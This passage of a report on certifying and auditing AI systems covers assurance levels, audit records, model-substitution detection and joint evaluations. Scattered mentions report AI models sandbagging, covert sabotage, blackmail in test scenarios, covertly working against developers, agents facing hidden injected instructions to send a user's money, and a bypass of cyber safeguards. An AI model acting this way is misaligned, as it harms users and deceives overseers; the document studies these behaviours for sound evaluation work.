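The frameworks also leave out some risks. Brundage and colleagues compared policies from seven developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, with four categories of risk. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A developer could follow its policy perfectly and still have no records about some harms a customer cares about.

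Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but answers to the institute's survey and related documents gave reviewers some information about Meta's and Google DeepMind's arrangements. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so they may have better records than their grades suggest. Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the F that the Chinese developer Z.ai received for risk assessment, because Z.ai did answer. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

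### Third-party assessment at the end of 2025

A certifier also needs evidence from people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues reviewed how outsiders were assessing frontier AI as of December 2025 and organised their findings under seven headings.

| Dimension | What they found |
|---|---|
| Reporting | System cards, which developers publish with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards, describe outside assessments inconsistently and often omit the methods |
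| Access | Most evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs |
| Rigour | Methods and effort vary widely, and many benchmarks have quality problems |
| Standardisation | Standards are at an early stage, and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case |
| Continuous monitoring | Assessments are one-off, and companies often update systems without giving evaluators access for a new assessment |
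| Scope | Evaluators concentrate on models and seldom examine safety culture or safeguards across a whole platform |
| Scale and independence | A few developers take part voluntarily, and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money |

Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and often get only days. During that time, an overloaded provider may substitute a weaker or compressed version without telling them, so an evaluator who ran the same test on Monday and Thursday might have tested two different models. A certifier could not safely attribute even genuine results to a named version in that case.

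Poor reporting makes such problems hard to investigate. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the evaluators, so readers can't ask them what they did.

The review draws on published literature and, where there is none, on its authors' experience. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. They know about arrangements the public cannot see, but they may benefit if demand for audits grows. In mid-2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, which supports the authors' concern about independence.

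Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. They also mention a new forum for evaluators and proposals for common frameworks for designing and reporting evaluations. But at the end of 2025, a certifier could not have collected comparable outside assessments from all frontier developers, because most had not commissioned any.

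### Smaller developers

Writer and AI21 Labs are good evidence that a company can document its models without a frontier laboratory's budget. The reply that developers already hold the evidence needed for certification may therefore apply to some companies outside the frontier, even though Papakonstantinou and colleagues make their case mainly about frontier laboratories.

The type of customer may explain part of the difference. The four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, demand for certificates from these buyers might lead more developers to keep the necessary records.

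But the comparison is weak. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports for the index, compared with two of the seven mixed companies, and companies that wrote their own reports generally scored higher. The scores may partly reflect willingness to spend several weeks answering questions. Amazon, one of the four business-focused companies, scored only 39.

### Deployers

Neither index covers deployers, but the NIST report by Rao and colleagues on monitoring deployed systems describes their difficulties. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants included developers, deployers and evaluators.

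An organisation may not know which AI systems it uses. The report describes workplaces where staff have an approved AI tool but use other services through personal accounts. A list of approved models could look complete and still omit the system that wrote half of a department's letters. Auditors face the same completeness problem at frontier developers.

A deployed system may run across several pieces of infrastructure, each of which logs only part of what happened. The logs may also contain personal data that the organisation can't legally share without consent, or information it has promised business customers not to disclose. For example, a hospital could have a full record of a chatbot's conversations with patients but be unable to give it to an assessor.

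Incident records are hard to compare because each public incident database uses its own criteria. Some workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Others did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as distinct from a conventional security flaw. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

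Common rules could solve some of these problems. Organisations could agree on what counts as an incident, and contracts could specify who may read a log. But participants also said it is often unclear what to monitor, or what to do when monitoring reveals something unusual. One explained that teams calculate metrics differently for each use, which makes it hard to build shared monitoring tools. Organisations using a common format would still have to decide which measurements to make.

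The greatest uncertainty may be about people. Rao and colleagues recorded a wider range of problems with monitoring how people and AI systems interact than with any other kind of monitoring. The subject also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the research literature, which they take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. They also list defining metrics for benefits to people as a challenge. A certifier seeking evidence of outcomes would need progress on both the monitoring and the metrics.

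The report shows what experienced people find difficult, but not how common each difficulty is. A participant who complained about unclear metrics might work for a company with years of well-organised logs, while a company with no logs might not have sent any participants.

Studies of audit tools have a different weakness. The interviews by Ojewale and colleagues can show what auditors lack, and their catalogue can show which tools are available, but a tool's availability doesn't show that a deployer uses it or keeps the results. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that available tools still tend to cover only one stage of a system's life, a problem that Raji and colleagues identified more than five years ago. A deployer that used one tool for testing and another for monitoring would have to connect the two sets of records itself.

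### How far existing evidence extends

Whether developers' existing evidence could support certification depends on the kind of record. Of the 13 model developers in the transparency index, 12 published some capability tests. A base-tier certificate could use these tests if developers agreed on how to run them and let an assessor repeat them.

There is good public evidence of risk evaluations for about five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier, and IBM and AI21 Labs outside it. Others may have unpublished evaluations. Five is far fewer than the "many responsible organizations" on which the base tier is supposed to rest, and a company such as IBM may not test for the same dangers as a company with much more capable models.

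Logs are probably more widespread than public sources can show, because a company that charges customers for each use of a model has to count those uses. But a billing log might record that an insurer's agent processed 3,000 words on Tuesday without recording which claim it rejected. An assessor would need a record of the decision, and neither index measures how many companies keep one.

The claim is weakest for deployers. Neither the indexes nor the NIST report gives the share of deployers that keep a list of their models, detailed logs or an incident register. The difficulties practitioners describe make it doubtful that a typical deployer could hand over all three today. Asking deployers whether they keep an incident register would not settle the question, because a company with an empty register could truthfully answer yes. Researchers would learn more by asking a random sample of deployers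 for last month's entries.

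## Which records an auditor needs and which of them exist

The records a certifier needs depend on the tests it plans to run on them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists example records for five phases of a model's life and suggests a test for each. The list is for internal auditors, who report to the developer's board and can in principle see everything. An outside certifier would want much the same records but have to negotiate for them.

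### Records by lifecycle phase

The table condenses the list from Gomez and colleagues. The last column is an inference, because they do not say which records developers hold. "Routine" means ordinary engineering or management produces the record. "Not comparable" means leading developers have some version of the record, but its form differs between companies. "New" means somebody would have to create the record.

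| Phase | Record | Auditor's test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework | Find a decision that it stopped or changed | Not comparable |
| Governance | Board and risk committee minutes | Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Routine |
| Governance | Numerical limits on acceptable risk | Compare each release with the limits | Mostly new |
| Data | Origin and handling of training data | Trace a worrying output back to its source | Record routine, tracing new |
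| Data | Privacy assessments | Check that the company met deadlines for deletion requests | Routine |
| Data | Filtering logs | Confirm that filters caught known kinds of harmful material | Not comparable |
| Development | Saved model weights | Check that the tested and deployed versions match | Routine |
| Development | Change logs for code and settings | Look for unauthorised changes | Routine |
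| Development | Bias test reports | Check that staff dealt with each concern | Not comparable |
| Testing before release | Full red-teaming reports | Check that fixes address causes, not just the testers' prompts | Not comparable |
| Testing before release | Dangerous-capability tests | Check that testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities | Not comparable |
| Use | Activity and security logs | Study attacks that the company blocked | Routine |
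| Use | Incident reports | Check that each incident led to a suitable change | Not comparable |

Developers already keep most of these records routinely or would only need to put them in a common format, which supports the view that certification can rely on existing evidence. A developer has to store a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) to run it, and software teams normally keep a history of changes to their code.

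Two entries need more than a common format. Safety frameworks rarely contain numerical limits, so an auditor often has nothing to compare a release with. Tracing an output to its training data is harder still, because a developer may know where every document came from without knowing which ones shaped a particular answer.

Developers can also delete routine records before anyone examines them. Gomez and colleagues invented a sample audit finding in which a company deleted conversation logs on its usual schedule before anyone had investigated the incident the logs recorded. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days.

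Access requires more work. Gomez and colleagues would let general auditors read policies through the company's ordinary systems, but restrict weights and red-teaming logs to technical specialists working in a "clean room". This computing environment has no outside network or clipboard, and it records everything the visitor does. Companies already use similar arrangements to exchange secrets before a merger, so a developer could copy a known design.

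The list leaves out when a developer retires a model and who continues to offer it, both of which a certifier would need to know. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Incident reports are the only outcome evidence on the list.

### What an audit of one component misses

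Many records in the table describe a single part of a system, such as its data, model or filters, but faults often arise where parts meet. Davis and colleagues illustrate this with three audits at a hospital. The first checks for formatting errors in patient records sent to a diagnostic model. The second examines how doctors use the model's recommendations to decide whom to treat first. The third follows a chatbot's summaries of patient notes into a separate model that predicts risk. Testing the diagnostic model on clean data would not detect problems at any of these points.

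Few audits check compatibility, completeness or whether anyone has clear authority to overrule the system. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, about 40 assess technical performance, but only six assess compatibility, such as whether two pieces of software run matching versions. Five assess completeness, including whether the audit covers the range of settings where people use the system, and four assess authority to overrule it. One study that set out to audit systems for diagnosing skin cancer reported only measures of the model, such as the share of cancers it detected.

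These counts show what researchers write about, not how often such faults occur. Aviation better illustrates how serious they can be. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly to control software that the company updated without adequate review and partly to pilots' lack of training in handling the resulting errors. Audits of how aircraft parts work together were already mandatory, so the crashes also suggest that such audits have limits.

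The missing evidence often spans two companies. Only about a quarter of the documents involve outside vendors, and developers rarely worked with the firms that build on their models to trace faults between their systems. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, its dependence on other firms' data and models limited what the auditors could examine. The insurer with a claims-handling agent would have the same difficulty if an update to the model it rents made the agent reject more claims.

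Brundage and colleagues use the name "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct finding about one part. They describe four ways it can happen at a frontier developer:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the flagship product while staff use an internal model with wider permissions.
- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same, but the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
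- **Unsafe combinations.** A model refuses a harmful request in a chat window but helps with it when a larger program splits the task into innocent-looking steps.
- **Mismatched security.** The public product is well protected, but the weights sit on servers that are not. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

One proposal is to audit the whole company, which avoids some errors but makes the measurements less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. A certifier may therefore have to choose between a repeatable score for a model and a less certain conclusion about the system people use.

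### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels describe how many of these errors an audit can rule out and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Higher levels require more time, money and access. They do not imply a more favourable result, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
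|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
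| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

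At AAL-1, auditors reach a conclusion about only one system. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to break the safeguards and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They largely accept what the company tells them about everything else.

At AAL-2, auditors draw conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, check whether the model deliberately underperforms, and compare release checklists with what staff say happened. They also check that the audited model is the one customers receive. The records they need are close to those listed by Gomez and colleagues, so AAL-2 is roughly the highest level an auditor can reach with existing records. Auditors at this level still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

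AAL-3 auditors rely much less on that trust. They watch training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, study how the models work internally, and withdraw a certificate automatically when something important changes. The company they audit can't pay them.

AAL-4 is for audits, such as checks on an agreement between rival countries, in which the auditor must expect a well-funded attempt to cheat. Auditors would test samples of hardware to destruction and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power or theft.

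### The readiness forecasts after eleven months

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready in early to mid-2026. They thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The judgement about AAL-1 has held up. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, another version without the usual restrictions, and the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire. This is close to the access AAL-1 requires, although OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

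Some tests are shorter than those envisaged under AAL-1. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers reported. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days in 2026 testing two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5.

The forecast for AAL-2 depended on companies protecting their secrets during an audit and on auditors agreeing on standard methods. By November 2026, one company, OpenAI, had made progress on access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to resources such as model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This access goes beyond AAL-2 in some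 respects. But each firm examines particular questions, such as whether a model might covertly work against its developers, and most of the findings are still to come.

Standard audit methods are further behind. In September, NPR reported that outside evaluators still had no uniform rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California had asked experts whether the state should even set standards for an adequate AI audit. An AAL-2 audit may now be possible at a willing company, but two auditors might conduct it so differently that nobody could compare their conclusions.

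Early 2027 now looks too soon for AAL-3, which needs outside evaluators with ample resources and a clear view of how developers build their models. A summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, describes evaluators as lacking both. AAL-4 is more speculative. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a way for rival countries to check each other's AI computing, but presents it as a working draft and asks engineers to point out its mistakes.

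### From existing files to new infrastructure

Up to AAL-2, auditors mostly read, sample and repeat what the developer has already done. At higher levels, they need systems that record events as they happen and that the developer can't alter without being detected. Three such systems are particularly important.

**Continuous change detection** begins at AAL-2 with statistical signatures. An auditor sends a model a fixed set of questions, stores the pattern of its answers, and later compares that pattern with answers from the public service. *KBF* (2026) uses facts at the edge of what a model knows, where models differ most in what they get right. In tests on 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and raised no false alarms. In a test of 28 services from resellers, seven did not match the model they claimed to offer.

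Such tests are better at exposing a mismatch than at confirming a match. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied a similar test to resellers, warns that passing it does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. The method in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) deliberately counts a compressed version of a model as the same model. That is reasonable for catching a fraudulent reseller, but less suitable for a certifier who wants to know whether compression has weakened the model's refusals.

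A certifier also needs to notice when a single model changes. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined a code that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Every name returned at least 37 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. This was true even of names with a fixed date, which customers use when they want a model that does not change.

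OpenAI has not publicly documented exactly what the code means, and a new code might reflect different hardware, so the result does not show that the models behaved differently. It does show that an auditor can't withdraw a certificate every time the code changes, because the certificate would rarely last an hour.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for deciding which changes matter. A large shift in dangerous abilities or in refusals would require a full new evaluation. A smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and developers would have a fixed time to disclose a change to a part such as a filter or a set of instructions. The numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and developers could learn to keep results on the test questions steady while other behaviour changed.

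**Compute accounting** means tracking computing power to check that a company used it as it claims. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which could provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its declared work accounts for 60 million, the auditor has to find out whether the other 12 million were idle or went into an undisclosed model. This is one way to address the completeness problem, since a hidden model still uses chips.

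Developers have records of how they allocate computing power, and AAL-2 auditors would read them. At AAL-3, the records would need cryptographic proof of what the chips did, so that a company could not label a secret training run as maintenance. Brundage and colleagues consider such proof technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take most claims about computing power on trust.

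**Tamper-evident logs** and protected hardware address the remaining problem: the developer controls its own records. With hardware attestation, the model runs in a protected part of a chip that records which weights and settings it loaded and signs each response. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the weights. If the developer changes a setting, the hardware produces a different report. *Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that runs safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 this way.

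Extending this to commercial services would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing the signing keys, which Ristea and Mavroudis say does not yet exist for AI. Brundage and colleagues mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected evaluations, but only on small systems outside production. The claim that certification needs no new instruments therefore becomes implausible somewhere between AAL-2 and AAL-3.

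Simpler measures would still help, such as labeling each model version with a hash, a code computed from the file's exact contents. The hosting company Replicate already does this for its customers, so an evaluator can record the hash and later ask for the identical version. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

### A worked example of one release

Suppose a developer released a coding agent on 1 March. The developer claims that the deployed system is the one it tested in February and that it followed its release rule. Under the rule, it may release a model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks only if the model's safeguards block at least 99% of a set of misuse requests. A safety committee must also approve the release beforehand. In February, the model completed 30% of the attacks and the safeguards blocked 99.4% of the requests.

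This is an AAL-2 claim. Brundage and colleagues give a very similar one as their example of what an AAL-2 auditor might conclude.

The auditor first has to settle what "the system it tested" means. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber evaluations use weaker safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. In the example, the developer would have run the attack test without safeguards and the refusal test with them. Only the weights have to match the released product for the attack test, but everything has to match for the refusal test, including the filters and the developer's instructions to the model.

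A developer that fixes the problems its testers find releases a system slightly different from the one they tested, so the auditor needs results from after the last fix. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a way around all of OpenAI's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable to verify the final configuration.

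Six records would cover the claim. The table answers the six questions from the first section for each record. The answers describe a leading developer in late 2026, and several are inferences from what developers publish and what auditors have asked for.

| Record | Exists? | Kept? | Open to an outsider? | Authentic? | Comparable? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and deployed weights | Yes | If staff saved the tested version | On site at most | A hash proves a match, but not which file the servers run | Yes | For the model alone |
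| Filters, instructions and other settings | Probably, in several places | Probably | Rarely | The developer controls them | No agreed list of parts | If the list is complete |
| Raw test results | Yes | Probably | In part | The auditor can repeat a sample | Tests differ | If they postdate the last fix |
| Release rule in force on 1 March | Yes | Yes | Yes, if published | Dated public copies help | Rules differ | If its thresholds are definite |
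| Committee decision, with objections | Unknown | Unknown | From AAL-2 | Interviews can test it | Forms differ | Yes, for the rule |
| Changes since 1 March | In part | Varies | In part | The developer controls them | No | Yes, for later use |

Public documents don't establish that the deployed system is the one that was tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures were the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

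OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not state whether they came from the version dated 7 August 2025 that customers can request. One researcher did the scoring for the study and a co-author checked the evidence, but they used only public material and ordinary access. OpenAI presumably knows which version it tested, so an auditor with access to its internal records might find out in an afternoon.

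The auditor would compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the deployed weights. If they match, the files are identical. The auditor would still need to see that the company's servers load that file, perhaps by watching engineers start a server. Checking the settings would take longer because they change more often and several teams may control them. A certificate for the coding agent would also have to name the service it covers, because sellers may filter the same model differently. Microsoft applies content filters by default to the OpenAI models it sells, but OpenAI does not apply those filters to its own service for developers.

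The release rule is easier to check because its thresholds are numbers. The auditor can repeat a sample of both tests and compare the scores. The committee's approval must carry a date before 1 March. If the committee signed on 2 March, the developer broke its rule, even if the product is safe. The auditor should also read the full minutes, since a summary might omit an objection, and interview any member who objected. The certificate would then show that the developer followed its own rule. It would not let a buyer compare the agent with a rival whose developer allows 40% instead of 20%.

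With enough access, a certifier could do all this with records a careful developer already has. It could state that the tested and deployed weights matched on 1 March, that repeated tests gave similar scores, and that the committee approved the release in time. But suppose the developer loosens a filter on 20 April because customers complain that the agent refuses harmless requests. The statements about 1 March would still be true, but a customer who signs up in May would receive a system nobody has tested. To cover that customer, the certifier would need a complete record of changes, a rule for deciding which changes require new tests, and a way to detect changes the developer doesn't report.

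## Trials of whether outsiders can verify and compare the evidence

The coding-agent example assumed that the auditor would read every record correctly and that a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. Researchers and government institutes have tested both assumptions since late 2024. In some trials, outsiders assessed a system using whatever evidence they could get, while in others several assessors tested the same models and compared results.

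### Assessments of real systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes an assurance process that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed and tried on two systems. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the leaders who set an organisation's goals to the communities a system affects, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then rates each stage of the system's life on a four-step scale, rating how the team worked separately from what resulted. One of the four possible overall grades means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

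The first system tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The second helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

The interviews revealed problems that a test score would not show. The firm built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. One user of the housing tool wanted to know what effect it had but had no way to find out.

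However, the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation for either system. The trial shows what an assessor can learn by interviewing staff, but financial auditors don't accept interviews as sufficient proof that a control works. Staff can also forget details, especially on long projects. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one user struggled to answer questions about work done long before.

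No second team rated the same systems, so the trial can't show whether different assessors would have given the same grades. Three of the six outside experts consulted thought errors could arise, for example because assessors differ in skill and judgement. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that funded the research, but the paper presents its results only as early evidence.

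The attempt to certify the emotion-recognition program EmoPy had more documents to work with, but the creators of the film installation had not disclosed which model it used. Autischer and colleagues assumed it was the standard EmoPy model, trained to recognise anger, fear, calm and surprise, so they assessed the wrong system if the installation used a different one.

The Fraunhofer catalogue also has no guidance on how to answer its questions, and it relies on documents without requiring anyone to examine the code. Two assessors could therefore read the same documents and answer differently. Only one team attempted the assessment, so nobody knows how often that would happen. Autischer and colleagues think a more technical catalogue from the testing company TÜV Austria could help, but TÜV has not published it in full.

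### Evidence from the wrong case

An assessor who has the right records can still misuse them. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using a small AI model as the auditor.

The auditor read 60 passages from AI laws and policies and reported on the issues in each, such as who has to do what. It wrote ten reports per passage, each using a different package of evidence. Some packages contained extracts from the passage. Others contained "internal" evidence, meaning readings of what happened inside a second model as it processed the passage. In one package, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the auditor was not told.

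Human reviewers scored the reports from four of these conditions on a scale of 1 to 5, using reference answers written beforehand. Higher scores are better, except for misuse.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
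| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With the mismatched evidence, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning the auditor understood the passage but supported its conclusions with irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Counting citations would not have exposed the problem, because the auditor cited 9.65 pieces of evidence per report when the evidence was mismatched, almost as many as the 10.13 it cited when given genuine internal evidence.

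On a subset of 20 passages, two reviewers agreed much more closely about misuse of irrelevant evidence than about whether a report was correct. They gave the same correctness score to 48% of reports and were within one point of each other on 91%, but most scores were 4 or 5, so scores that close could easily happen by chance. After a correction for chance, their agreement was 0.25 for correctness and 0.88 for misuse, where 1 is perfect.

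A human auditor or a more capable model might have noticed the swap. But this auditor also had an advantage, because it could find the right answer in the passage without using the evidence. An auditor who mistakes one company's refund log for another's has no other source for the answer. Yoo considers controls like this one essential, and a certifier could test its own staff the same way, by putting a record from another system into a file and seeing whether the assessor objects.

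### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have run three joint exercises to learn how to test models together. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first. In October and November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

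On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team initially measured a score of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

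On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US team's. No team had made a mistake this time. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. Both methods are legitimate, because the first shows what the model can do with some effort and the second is closer to what a casual user would get. But if a certificate required a score of 80, the model would have passed only in the US team's run.

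Those benchmarks had definite right answers. The second exercise required more judgement because it tested whether a model's safeguards work in different languages. It covered ten languages and five categories, including privacy and violent crime, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

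The third exercise, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but came with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two AI judges and human annotators decided whether the agent had passed.

Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign. In others, the agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but some judges counted it as a pass.

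The human annotators also disagreed with each other. For example, it was unclear whether an agent should send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some annotators forced such cases into a pass or a fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Part of the gap between people and AI judges may therefore come from unclear rules.

The exercise also included 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two agents, Model E and Model F, on each challenge ten times and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped.

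Chance affected the results much more. On the easier benchmark, Model F solved 45 of the 79 challenges in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. An assessor who tried each challenge only once could get a different score by repeating the test. About five attempts per challenge removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove.

The report on the exercise also names the wrong model in one of its key findings. According to its detailed analysis, making the output more random reduced Model E's success rate, but the key findings list the decline under Model F. A certifier who read only the key findings would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the data were sound.

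Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran in 2025, matched specialist testing firms with organisations that had deployed generative AI applications. Such applications are closer to what most customers would want certified. Because each pair tested its own application, the pilot could show whether outsiders can test a deployed product, but not whether two testers would agree about the same one.

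### How far AI judges agree with people

Certifiers would probably need AI judges, because few could afford to have people read tens of thousands of transcripts. The judges' reliability seems to depend on how definite the question is.

In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), people and an AI judge agreed on 96% of 941 decisions about whether an agent had met written criteria. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), agreement between people and an AI judge was 98.4% on whether an analysis was faithful to a reference answer, but only 76% on its quality. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how models behave under pressure, people and an AI judge chose the same category (pass, borderline or fail) for 70% of scenarios. These studies used different models and measures, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

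Even rare disagreements can affect a final score. The *SkillForgeBench* judge differed from people on less than 4% of individual decisions, but in one run it gave agents a strict score of 26% for following the right process, while people gave them 20%, a difference of three tasks out of 50.

AI judges can also disagree with each other. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), two judges gave the same label to 81% of 51,279 messages. People checked 40 messages and agreed with the judges' final label on 33. In two of the seven disagreements, the judges' label led to the model passing.

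Agreement with one person is also an imperfect standard. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) collected about five ratings for each of 900 chatbot responses from a total of 468 crowd workers. The AI judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Individual workers' agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32. A certifier that hired one person to check each response might get less consistent results than the judge's.

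### Two developers test each other's models

In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's results for four OpenAI models and two Claude models. OpenAI (2025) published its results for the same six. Each company relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could run its tests.

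The two companies agreed on some broad findings. For instance, both thought OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was among the best behaved in many of their tests. But both warned against precise comparisons and gave several reasons in their reports why the scores would not support them.

The first is that Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues think the set-up was almost certainly responsible. In a separate test of covert sabotage, their system discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have held back the OpenAI models that rely on it most. Claude's higher success rate at sabotage is therefore weak evidence of which company's models are more dangerous.

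The tests also favoured some models. Anthropic had to modify its blackmail scenarios to run them on o3 and o4-mini, so it could not directly compare their blackmail rates (9% and 1%) with those of other models. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions reused attacks that people had devised against specific models. A different model might resist those attacks but be vulnerable to others.

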